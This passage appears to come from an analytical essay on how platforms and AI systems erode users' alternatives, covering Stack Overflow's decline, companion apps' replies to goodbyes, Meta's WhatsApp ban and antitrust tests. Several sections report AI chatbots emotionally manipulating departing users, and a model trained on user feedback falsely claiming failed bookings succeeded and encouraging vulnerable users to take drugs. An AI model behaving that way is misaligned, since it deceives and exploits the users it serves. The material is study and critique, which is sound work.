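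Questions fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. If they had kept falling at that rate, the site would have received about 820,000 in 2025, but it received about 109,000. By this rough calculation, the earlier trend would account for around two fifths of the fall since 2022. The slower decline from 2016 to 2022 would account for about a quarter.

AI is probably responsible for much of the rest. Han and colleagues found that almost all of the decline in easy questions was in topics on which the site already had plenty of material, which are also the topics chatbots had most to learn from. Saturation would produce a similar pattern, but gradually, and they found no comparable shift between topics from 2019 to 2022. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues likewise found larger falls for widely used programming languages.

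Some of the site's moderators went on strike from June to August 2023, which Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, counts as a separate reason not to attribute everything after 2022 to AI. But the strike was about the company's policy on AI-written answers, so it was hardly independent of AI, and it came too late to affect the six-month study. There may be no exact share of the decline that AI caused. If departures cause further departures, the moderators' treatment of newcomers could have left the site with fewer committed users, and chatbots would then have made the remaining users leave faster.

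In 2023 Stack Overflow predicted that beginners might ask fewer questions, but that AI would bring more people into programming, with new questions to ask. More people may be programming, but they are not asking their questions on the site.

### A substitute trained on the site's own answers

Chatbots learned to answer programming questions partly from Stack Overflow. Han and colleagues note that Meta's language model LLaMA and models trained on The Pile, a public collection of text, used material from the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow. The volunteers' answers therefore helped build the chatbots that drew their readers away, which some would call an attack on the site.

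The pattern of losses gives this view some support. Easy questions disappeared fastest in the subjects that volunteers had covered most thoroughly, so their past work contributed to the losses. Chatbots also rarely link to the answers they learned from, which deprives volunteers of the readers and recognition that gave them a reason to write. The volunteers had published under a Creative Commons licence, which allows anyone to reuse their work but requires credit. Someone who agreed to this in 2012 was very unlikely to be thinking of chatbots, and lawyers disagree about whether the credit requirement applies to training.

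On the other side, training AI models on the site left every answer as readable as before, and the licence permits commercial reuse, including by competitors. If a programmer had learned from the site for ten years and then written an excellent textbook, the book might also have reduced the number of questions, and few people would call it an attack. AI models can answer millions of people a day, which makes the harm larger than a textbook's but doesn't make it deliberate.

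The second view is more convincing on whether the degradation was deliberate. An AI developer would have had the same reason to train on the answers if Stack Overflow had already closed, so the training did not depend on making the site worse. The volunteers may still have been entitled to payment or credit, because a company can use people's work unfairly without trying to destroy the place where they do it.

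AI companies have mixed interests in Stack Overflow's decline. They need people to write about new tools so that future models can learn about them, and a site with few contributors supplies little of that writing. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that a leading company can learn from its users' private conversations, while its rivals are left with less public material. Such a company might gain from the decline even if it did nothing to cause it.

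Stack Overflow later made licensing deals with AI companies, including a partnership with OpenAI in 2024. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) records that users protested over the use of their data. In February 2026, Stack Overflow and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, launched a system that charges AI companies for each visit by their software. The money goes to Stack Overflow, not to the people who wrote the answers. The open licence weakens the company's negotiating position, because an AI developer that rejects its price can still use much of the archive. Reddit, which has more control over its content, had disclosed $203 million in data licensing contracts by February 2024.

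The decline came from millions of separate decisions to ask a chatbot instead, and from a moderation system that was already driving newcomers away. Programmers gained quicker answers, and AI companies gained customers. There is no evidence that any of them wanted the site to empty. By the profit test, this is incidental erosion, since programmers would presumably have left for an equally good chatbot run by a charity.

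### Consent by each user and consent by all

Everyone who left Stack Overflow for a chatbot chose to, and most presumably benefited, but they might not all have agreed to the resulting loss of contributors.

Suppose 101 programmers share a forum, and each gets 0.5 a year from every other member who takes part, so the forum is worth 50 a year to each. A new chatbot is worth 60. If each programmer splits the gain of 10 equally with the provider, as Ana and Ben did, someone with a fallback of 50 pays 5 for the chatbot and keeps 55. The first person to leave the forum therefore gains 5, while the other 100 each lose 0.5 from their fallback, or 50 in total.

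The forum is now worth only 49.5 to the next person, so leaving is slightly more attractive, and it becomes more so with each departure. Once everyone has left, the forum is worth nothing to anyone who returns alone. When the price comes up for renewal, an equal split gives the provider 30 and each programmer 30, which is 20 less than each programmer had before the chatbot existed. Nobody accepted less than their fallback, so the participation constraint held at every step. But if the 101 programmers had voted at the start on whether to move together, knowing the later price, they would have refused.

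People can also end up worse off without a price rise. In Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, people work in pairs and choose whether to do their share by hand, give it to an AI system or do nothing. Both partners benefit equally from each contribution. AI saves effort, but its work gets worse as more people use it, because new models are trained on the output of old ones. Each person who switches to AI gets the full benefit of the effort they save but bears only part of the loss in quality.

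Baumann and colleagues prove that if people would do a task by hand without AI, and AI's quality falls fast enough with use that some of them still do, introducing AI always lowers the average payoff. In their example, half the population ends up using AI and everyone's payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. The result assumes that AI gets worse with use, but chatbots have so far become better at programming while Stack Overflow has emptied, so the model describes a risk that has not materialized.

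Real programmers are also better protected than the 101 in the example, because several companies sell chatbots. A customer who rejects one company's price can go to another, which may keep prices down even if no forum survives. The 101 could in principle return to the forum together, and it would again be worth 50 to each of them. But some would have to return first, and they would find nobody there to answer their questions.

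## Systems rewarded for keeping their users

Programmers left Stack Overflow because chatbots answered faster, and the chatbot companies could win them over without the site emptying. Companies have a more direct stake in keeping users of companion apps, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so a user who stays longer usually brings in more revenue.

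De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what AI companion apps do when a user says goodbye. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and among the longest conversations more than half did. Unlike closing the window, saying goodbye gives the app a chance to reply before the user leaves.

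The researchers tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. They had the language model GPT-4o play the user and exchange four messages with the companion. Then they sent a goodbye picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that tried to keep the user from leaving. No human user sent the goodbyes, although the abstract and Tangermann's *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You* both call them "real farewells".

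Five of the apps tried to keep the user in 37.4% of replies on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. It is run by a public benefit corporation, which is legally committed to a public purpose as well as profit, and it was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted this result and take it as a sign that an app's purpose influences its behaviour. One app is weak evidence for that, and the rates for the other five don't clearly vary with their sources of income. Chai carried advertising and sold extras, yet its rate was less than half of Replika's.

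### What the replies did to people who wanted to leave

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 1,161 people online to talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. Everyone then had to send a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could press a button to leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The table gives the averages and how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies from the real apps, some of which used more than one tactic.

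| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Jessie's reply in the experiment | Time stayed after it | Messages sent after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Wishes the user a calm day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 15.5% | Wants to say one more thing first | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraining the user | 13.4% | Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
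| Pressing for an answer | 19.8% | Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Objecting that it is too soon | 34.2% | Protests that they were just getting to know each other | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claiming to be hurt or needy | 21.1% | Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | – | – |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The hint worked best, and people who received it sent nearly 16 times as many messages as those who got a polite goodbye. Press reports often give the figure as 14, which counts only the increase. The extra conversation lasted less than a minute and a half. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, people said again that they were leaving, often politely.

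Questionnaire answers suggest that people stayed because the hint made them curious and the more forceful replies made them angry enough to write back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, but neither is much like using a companion for months. Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. A companion's claim to be hurt might affect those users more than it affected strangers, or they might have learned to ignore it.

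In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to give up the app, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 46 for a neutral reply, 74 for the restraint, 70 for the claim to be hurt and 43 for the hint. The hint, which had kept people longest, therefore did not make them rate themselves more likely to leave. A company that tracked only session lengths and cancellations would see the hint as a clear improvement, even if nobody there had read it.

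A companion user's fallback is whatever they would do without the app, such as spending the evening with friends. A reply that makes them feel guilty lowers the value of that fallback, at least briefly, by making it less pleasant to leave. The hint makes staying look more attractive than it is, without changing the fallback. It would be a more serious loss if someone neglected their friends for so long that they had nobody to go back to, but experiments lasting a few minutes can't measure that.

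WIRED asked the five companies for comment for its article *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*. Character.ai said it had not reviewed the study. Replika said its companion lets users log off easily and even encourages breaks, and that it would look at the researchers' methods and examples. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz did not respond. Later work suggests the problem extends beyond companion apps. Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, also looked at ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude when they catalogued manipulative designs in chatbots, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*.

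Nobody outside the companies knows what caused the clinging replies. De Freitas and colleagues mention training, developers' instructions and accidental effects of fine-tuning as possible causes, and they don't know whether the designers are aware of the behaviour. Users may also have contributed. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and users create the characters on Character.ai, so some people may have written possessive characters because they wanted them.

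### How training can find a tactic nobody proposed

A language model's replies to the same message vary at random. Suppose a companion receives 1,000 goodbyes in a day, and ten of its replies happen to include a hint that it has more to say. If real users behaved like those in the experiment, these ten replies would bring in about 36 further messages, against two or three for ten neutral ones. If training makes replies more likely when many messages follow them, hints will become more common each day, even if nobody thought of the tactic.

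This can happen even when a company trains each version of its model on something harmless. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated it with simple programs. The paper considers systems that recommend news articles and are scored on how well they predict what users will click on. Such a system can raise its score by predicting better, but also by changing its users, or driving some of them away, so that those who remain are easier to predict.

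Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when a system doesn't respond to it, for instance because its training counts only immediate results. They tested whether changing the training method could make a system start responding to a hidden incentive. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. Always defecting therefore loses half a point per round, while always cooperating breaks even.

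The researchers trained the program only on its score in the current round, so it should have learned to defect. They wanted it to defect, because cooperating would mean giving something up now to improve its own future circumstances, as a recommender might do to make its users more predictable. With ordinary training, the programs almost always defected.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth and slightly varies their settings. Many copies now learned to cooperate, especially when there were many copies and the intervals were short. Each copy still learned only from the current round, but copies that happened to cooperate more had better scores at each replacement, so their habits spread.

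The company with the monthly trials does much the same thing when it keeps whichever version of its assistant brings more people back. Even if its engineers trained every version purely on the quality of single answers, choosing between versions this way could still make users more dependent.

Judging the versions over a shorter period might not prevent this. Some copies in the game cooperated even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the round before, which improves its current score. One common learning method also went wrong in three of five runs without any selection between copies, apparently because it picked up the same correlation.

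The researchers also built a simulated news site. Users became more interested in any topic the site showed them, and came back more often if they liked the top article. Recommenders trained with selection between copies became accurate sooner than the others, but they also changed their users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Because the researchers had designed the site so that recommendations would change its users, the result shows that selection can strengthen such an effect, but not that the effect occurs on real news sites. Even in the simulation, selection led to more change only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time.

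Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a remedy that repeatedly moves each program to a different copy of its environment. If a program sacrifices points to improve its future circumstances, the next program gets the benefit. In the game, this reduced cooperation almost to the level seen with ordinary training, though cooperation could still reach 20% with a small population and the shortest interval. Context swapping did not work well on the news site. A chatbot company could try something similar by moving users between versions during a trial, so that no version kept the users it had made dependent, but the poor result on the news site is a reason not to rely on this.

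### Language models trained on approval

Companies have usually trained chatbots on the judgements of paid reviewers. Feedback from users is free and reflects what they like, but a chatbot may be able to influence it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these reactions, collected new ones, and repeated both steps until its ratings stopped improving.

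The model developed harmful habits within a few rounds. In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, and it began to claim that the booking had gone through or to try to talk them out of travelling. In a therapy-like setting, it encouraged users to take drugs or steal when they wanted that encouragement.

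In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The researchers had described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the other 98% as independent. The trained model encouraged the 2% in their harmful plans and gave the rest sensible advice. It therefore did the most harm to the users who would presumably have found it hardest to manage without the chatbot. The trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

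Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by adding safety examples to the training data. This improved the model's scores on the standard tests but made little difference in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from claiming success, but the model then steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

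The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show what this kind of training can do if some users reward such replies, but not how many real users would. The 2% result suggests that a small number could be enough to produce the effect.

Meta has used feedback from real users, with milder results. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts as a training signal partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to use the chatbot the following week. Users who put hearts on a share of replies ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying.

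The Meta researchers trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions to help train a larger chat model. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 in the reward and safety a weight of 0.3, and compared three weights for hearts: 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The version with a heart weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the version with a heart weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Both became more bubbly in tone and scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell more at the higher heart weight.

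When training gave too much weight to hearts, the model began ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart when they close a conversation on a warm note, so a warm goodbye was a good way to get one. These goodbyes invited people to leave, the reverse of what De Freitas and colleagues found. Across users, giving hearts was correlated with staying, but training the model to collect hearts led to replies that ended conversations.

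Training on approval therefore doesn't always push a model towards keeping its users, because the effect depends on which signal is used. Han, Chen and colleagues mention whether a user returns the next day as another signal companies could choose, and training on that would have done little to reward a model for saying goodbye. They caution that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a model's replies. That may discourage companies from training on retention directly, but they can still use it to choose between finished versions, as in the monthly trials.

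### When changing a fallback raises the reward

One can often tell from a system's reward, before any training, whether the system would gain by influencing something. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) do this in *Agent Incentives* with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, starting with the system's decision and ending with its reward. They say a system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can raise its reward by influencing that variable. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

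For an assistant whose provider rewards it when customers stay, the path looks like this:

action → user's fallback → continued use → reward

A second arrow runs directly from the action to continued use, because people also stay with an assistant when it is good. Ana's bookkeeping system illustrates how to separate the two routes. Suppose it can either explain each entry as it goes or work silently. Explaining keeps her in practice, so her fallback remains at 40 a year. Working silently is a little more convenient for her, but her fallback drops to 20. The table gives invented probabilities that she renews her subscription.

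| What the system does | If her fallback is 40 | If her fallback is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Explains its work | 70% | 85% |
| Works silently | 75% | 90% |

The chance of renewal is 70% if the system explains its work and 90% if it works silently, so a system rewarded for renewals does best by working silently. To test whether it has an incentive over Ana's fallback, suppose the system works silently but Ana keeps the fallback she would have had if it had explained its work. The chance of renewal is then 75%. This differs from 90%, so the incentive exists. Of the 20 percentage points the system gains by working silently, five come from convenience and 15 from Ana's lost skill.

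The formal definition compares the same two figures. Let *R* be the reward under an optimal policy, and let *R*<sub>F(a)</sub> be the reward if the fallback took the value that some other action *a* would have given it and everything else stayed the same. The system has an instrumental control incentive over the fallback if, for every optimal policy, the expected values of *R* and *R*<sub>F(a)</sub> differ given the information available to the system when it acts. In this example, the expected values are 0.90 and 0.75.

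Now suppose the provider rewards the system only for producing accurate books quickly. Silence is still the best policy, and Ana's fallback still drops to 20. But the decline is now a side effect, because the system would score just as well if she had kept her skill. Ana loses as much either way, but the loss is easier to fix in this case. If an engineer found a way to keep Ana in practice without slowing the work, using it would not reduce the reward for accurate books. In the system rewarded for renewals, the same change would lower the success rate from 90% to 75%, and further training would tend to undo the improvement.

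A path in the diagram does not by itself mean that the system gains by making a fallback worse. The customers of a language course may renew because they can see themselves improving, in which case the course gains by building up their skill. One needs figures like those in the table to know the direction and the size of the effect, and for real assistants hardly anyone outside the companies has them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not measure how strong an incentive is, and that it works only if one knows which arrows to draw. (They also show how a change of objective can remove an incentive.)

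An incentive is also different from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) relates intention to an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas an incentive depends on whether the best policies would gain from control over the variable. Ana's system has the incentive even if it explains every entry, perhaps because it never happened to leave entries unexplained during training. Krueger and colleagues would say the incentive is present but the system does not pursue it. The diagram can show that an incentive exists, but it takes experiments like theirs to show whether a particular training method will lead a system to act on it.

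Looking for bad intentions could also miss the problem. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply. A reader looking for ill will in the reasoning would usually have found none, though the incentive was clear from how the researchers had set up the reward.

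### Who answers for a result that nobody chose

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users saw chatbots' flattery as a by-product of training, while others believed companies had chosen it to keep people using the product. Both views may be partly right, since a company can choose the reward and training can then produce the flattery.

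Users' reactions drive the training, but it would be hard to hold users responsible. Someone who gives one kind reply a thumbs up has no idea what a model will learn from a million of them. Users also can't be counted on to leave a manipulative app. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing manipulation that takes the form of a hint. Karpas adds that most US state bills on chatbot safety are about reminding users that they are talking to a machine. Very few users are unaware of that, according to Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology. A reminder also does not change what the provider rewards.

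The provider bears the most responsibility. It chose the reward, earns the money, and is usually the only party that can compare how users fare under different versions. It can't foresee every odd habit a model will pick up, and Meta's researchers surely didn't intend theirs to write "Bye! Sending Love!" But they did examine the model's behaviour, and they recommend balancing the reward more carefully as a result. Other providers can be expected to do at least that much, because the general risk has been public knowledge since Krueger and colleagues' experiments in 2020. Meta's researchers tracked hearts, helpfulness and safety but not how well users could manage without the chatbot, which other providers would also need to check.

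Like the managers in the monthly trials, a provider that measures the harm and leaves the reward unchanged has moved towards deliberate degradation. How far it has moved depends on its reasons, which its response to an alternative can show. Suppose Ana's provider learns that most of the gain from silent working comes from her lost skill, and its engineers offer an equally convenient version that would keep her in practice. If the provider rejects that version because fewer customers would renew, it has chosen her loss to protect renewals and can no longer claim that it kept the silent version for its convenience.

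## Meta's exclusion of rival chatbots from WhatsApp

Meta publicly announced that it would shut rival chatbots out of its messaging service, WhatsApp, whereas outsiders can only guess why some companion apps discourage users from leaving. People who use Meta's own chatbot, Meta AI, can fall back on other chatbots. For more than two years, they could reach some of these within WhatsApp, until Meta changed its terms for businesses.

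Companies use the WhatsApp Business API to exchange messages with WhatsApp users, for example to answer questions about an airline booking. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026) takes the API's history from the European Commission's decision in the case. Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, and makers of AI assistants then began using it to reach WhatsApp users. Luzia, one of the smaller assistants, arrived in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta did not charge for the assistants' replies.

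Meta was promoting its own assistant at the same time. It pre-installed Meta AI in WhatsApp in March 2025, and in July the Italian Competition Authority began investigating whether Meta was imposing the assistant on its users.

### What the new terms prohibited

On 15 October 2025 Meta announced terms that prohibit "AI Providers", which are companies that supply language models, general-purpose assistants or similar technology, from using WhatsApp's business interface to offer AI products. According to the text quoted by the Italian Competition Authority, the ban applies when AI is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" on offer, and Meta decides this "in its sole discretion". PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* explains that a travel company can still run a customer-support bot that uses AI.

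The terms applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp. OpenAI and Microsoft said they would withdraw their assistants. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) says OpenAI reported that 50 million people had been using ChatGPT through WhatsApp. Once the ban took full effect, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp in most of Europe.

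Meta gave two reasons for the ban. It said it had designed the interface for companies to talk to their customers, not to distribute chatbots (Digital Watch, *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants*, October 2025). A spokesperson also said that chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support" (Reuters, *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI*, 2025). Meta later added that the ban mattered less than regulators thought, because the interface was not a key distribution channel for chatbots.

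The technical reason is plausible, since people can chat with a general-purpose assistant for hours and Meta was carrying the replies for free. But the terms restrict businesses based on what they offer, not how many messages they send. They would allow a large airline's bot and exclude a small assistant such as Luzia, even if the airline's bot put more load on WhatsApp.

### The Italian and European orders

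The Italian Competition Authority widened its investigation in November 2025 to include the new terms. In December it ordered Meta to suspend them while the investigation continued (*A576*, 2025). Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed". Brazil's competition authority also obtained an exemption from the ban.

The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the European Union (EU), opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025. In February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures (temporary orders that apply until an investigation ends). On 4 March Meta agreed to let rival assistants back in for a per-message fee, so an answer sent in three parts cost the assistant's provider three fees. In April the Commission said the fee seemed to have the same effect as the ban. In May Meta offered a month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets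 EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

This did not satisfy the European Commission. Its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), dated 9 June, gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access. The Commission could fine Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover for disobeying. The order lasts until the Commission's final decision, or June 2029 at the latest.

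The Commission has not yet decided that Meta broke the law. To impose interim measures, it had to show that Meta appeared "at first sight" to be breaking competition rules, and that waiting risked serious and irreparable harm. It found that Meta had apparently been dominant in consumer messaging in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since at least January 2023. It also found that Meta had apparently abused this position by closing an interface it had previously opened to others.

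*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for. The complaint is stronger now than it was in June, because on 1 October 2026 Meta resumed charging ordinary businesses for replies to users, while AI providers in Europe still pay nothing for theirs.

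Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, its lawyers, Slaughter and May, say. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission had rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them and that the fee gave them real access. The Commission's main investigation was still open then. In April, the Commission had extended it to cover Italy, where a separate investigation was due to run until 31 December 2026.

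In late 2026, whether general-purpose assistants can operate on WhatsApp depends on the country. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), updated on 15 October, permits them only where the law requires Meta to do so.

| Where the user is | Are rival assistants allowed? | Does Meta charge them for replies? |
|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area | Yes | No, since 13 May 2026 |
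| Brazil | Yes | Yes, since 11 March 2026 |
| Türkiye | Yes, since 15 October 2026 | No |
| Anywhere else | No | – |

### How competition law separates attack from growth

A company can lose its rivals because customers prefer its product, much as programmers left Stack Overflow for chatbots that answered faster. Competition law has to permit this, since companies would have less reason to improve if they feared being punished for winning customers. The law therefore needs a way to distinguish winning customers with a better product from deliberately harming rivals.

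US law takes its basic distinction between illegal monopolisation and lawful growth from *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), a Supreme Court case about burglar and fire alarm services. Grinnell controlled companies with about 87% of the national market for alarms monitored from a central station. The companies had reached that position partly by buying competitors and agreeing to divide up territory. The Court said that a company monopolises illegally if it has monopoly power and wilfully acquired or maintained that power, as distinguished from growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

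Nearly every company wants to beat its rivals, so that desire doesn't show whether its conduct is illegal, although the word "wilful" seems to make the company's state of mind decisive. A memo about crushing the competition might come before an illegal contract or a price cut that customers welcome. In *United States v. Microsoft Corp.* (2001), a federal appeals court therefore focused on the effect of Microsoft's conduct and treated evidence of intent as relevant only so far as it helped the court understand the likely effect.

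The US government had accused Microsoft of protecting its Windows monopoly against Netscape's web browser and the Java programming technology. Developers might have used either to write programs that ran on any operating system, which would have made Windows easier to replace. The court said that the government first had to show that an act harmed competition, not just a competitor. If Microsoft then offered a legitimate reason for the act, the government had to rebut that reason or show that the harm outweighed the benefit.

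Applying these steps, the court reached different conclusions about acts that hurt the same rivals. It ruled for Microsoft over Windows sometimes opening Internet Explorer when the user had chosen another browser, because Microsoft said that some Windows features needed functions Netscape's browser lacked, and the government did not rebut this. It ruled against Microsoft for leaving Internet Explorer off the list of programs that users could remove, because Microsoft had offered no good reason for doing so.

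The court's ruling on Java was similarly split. Microsoft's version of Java ran programs faster on Windows but was incompatible with the version from Sun, Java's creator. The court held that developing an incompatible product was lawful. But Microsoft had also led developers to believe that programs written with its Java tools would run on other systems, when some would run only on Windows. The court held that this deception was illegal and supported its conclusion with internal Microsoft documents showing intent, though the harm was already fairly clear.

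Meta's claim about strain on its systems resembles Microsoft's successful defence of the browser override, but the Commission disputed Meta's claim, whereas Microsoft's defence went undisputed. Meta might do better in an American court. In 2021 a federal judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's challenge to an earlier Facebook policy of refusing competing apps access to its interfaces, because even a monopolist has no general duty to deal with its rivals. US courts recognise a narrow exception when a monopolist ends an arrangement that was profitable for it, but that exception would be hard to apply here because Meta was earning nothing from the assistants' replies.

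### The European standard

European law is stricter. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a company to be dominant but not to abuse its dominance. Broadly, a dominant company must not use methods that depart from competition on merit and could shut out rivals, unless it can justify them. Regulators do not have to prove intent, though they may cite it as evidence.

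Even a dominant company can normally refuse access to its own property lawfully. As Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains, a first refusal generally counts as abuse only when rivals cannot do without the access. Regulators can more easily condemn a company for withdrawing access it has already given, especially to something it chose to open to others. The distinction matters a lot for Meta because it let ChatGPT into WhatsApp and then removed it. OpenAI could hardly claim that it can't exist without WhatsApp, since ChatGPT has its own app and website.

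Schrepel describes the Commission's test as new. He notes that no earlier Commission order under Article 102 had set a price of zero, and that the decision leaves open what fee would be lawful. If withdrawing access is riskier than never giving it, the next company with a popular service may decide to keep it closed. Its users would then never get alternatives like those WhatsApp's users had from 2023. But people and companies make plans around an open service, and a company that can close it at will can wait to do so until they depend on it.

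### Would the act have paid if rivals had stayed?

Economists have tried to distinguish attacking a rival from growing by looking at how an act makes money. Janusz Ordover and Robert Willig proposed the best-known version of this approach in *An Economic Definition of Predation* (1981). They define predation as giving up profit a company could have earned alongside its rival, in order to drive the rival out and collect the extra profit that follows. Under this definition, regulators can judge an act by whether it would make business sense if the rival stayed, without having to establish what the managers intended.

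A later and simpler form is the "no economic sense" test, which the US government proposed to the Supreme Court in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). An act fails this test if it would make no economic sense for the company apart from its tendency to reduce competition. The profit test used for AccComp and the monthly trials is similar but rougher, and it applies to a whole decline instead of a single act by one company.

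Suppose a platform is considering a ban on rival apps. The ban would save it 3 in running costs but cost it 5 because some annoyed customers would leave. If the rivals went out of business, the platform would also gain 10 from their former customers. The test excludes that 10. Without it, the ban loses 2, so the ban fails the test because it makes sense only as a way of getting rid of the rivals.

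Now suppose the ban saves 6 in running costs instead of 3. It then makes a profit of 1 even if the rivals survive, so it passes.

| | Saving of 3 | Saving of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the ban | 5 | 5 |
| Platform's profit if rivals stay | −2 | 1 |
| Platform's profit if rivals leave | 8 | 11 |
| Result of the test | Fails | Passes |

The rivals suffer the same harm in both cases, and so do customers who would have preferred them. The main objection to the test is that a harmful act passes if it brings the company any independent benefit, however small compared with the harm. Steven Salop, an economist at Georgetown University, argued in 2006 that courts should look at the effect on consumers instead of the company's profits. Some ways of excluding rivals, such as adding a sentence to a contract, also cost almost nothing, so even a trivial saving lets them pass.

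Defenders of the test, such as Gregory Werden, then an economist at the US Department of Justice, reply that the law should encourage many acts that have independent benefits. A company that builds a more efficient factory may put its competitors out of business, but customers get lower prices. If courts had to weigh every such gain against the losses to rivals, companies could not know in advance what was legal, and some would compete less hard to be safe. Checking whether an act would be profitable on its own is also easier than estimating its effect on a whole market.

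This reply is persuasive for the factory but less so for the ban, because the platform may be able to get most of the saving with less harm. Suppose it could limit how many messages each business sends. The limit would cost 2 and save 5, for a profit of 3, and the rivals would stay. A platform with nothing to gain from their departure would choose the limit, because it would earn 3 instead of the 1 it would earn from the ban. If it chooses the ban, it gives up 2 in the hope of gaining 10. The ban therefore passes the simpler test but fails Ordover and Willig's original one, which counts profit the company could have earned by doing something else.

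Comparing an act with alternatives can be unfair to the company, because critics can usually think of a gentler measure afterwards, and the company may have had good reasons to doubt that it would work. The comparison is most convincing when the company has already tried the alternative.

### Applying the test to WhatsApp

Meta's ban might well pass the simpler test. Meta charged nothing for the assistants' replies, so removing the assistants saved it the cost of carrying those messages without losing any fees. The ban probably annoyed some users, but few are likely to leave a messaging service that all their friends use over the loss of a chatbot. Even a company with no chatbot of its own might have wanted to stop carrying so much free traffic. Meta has not published the figures needed to check this.

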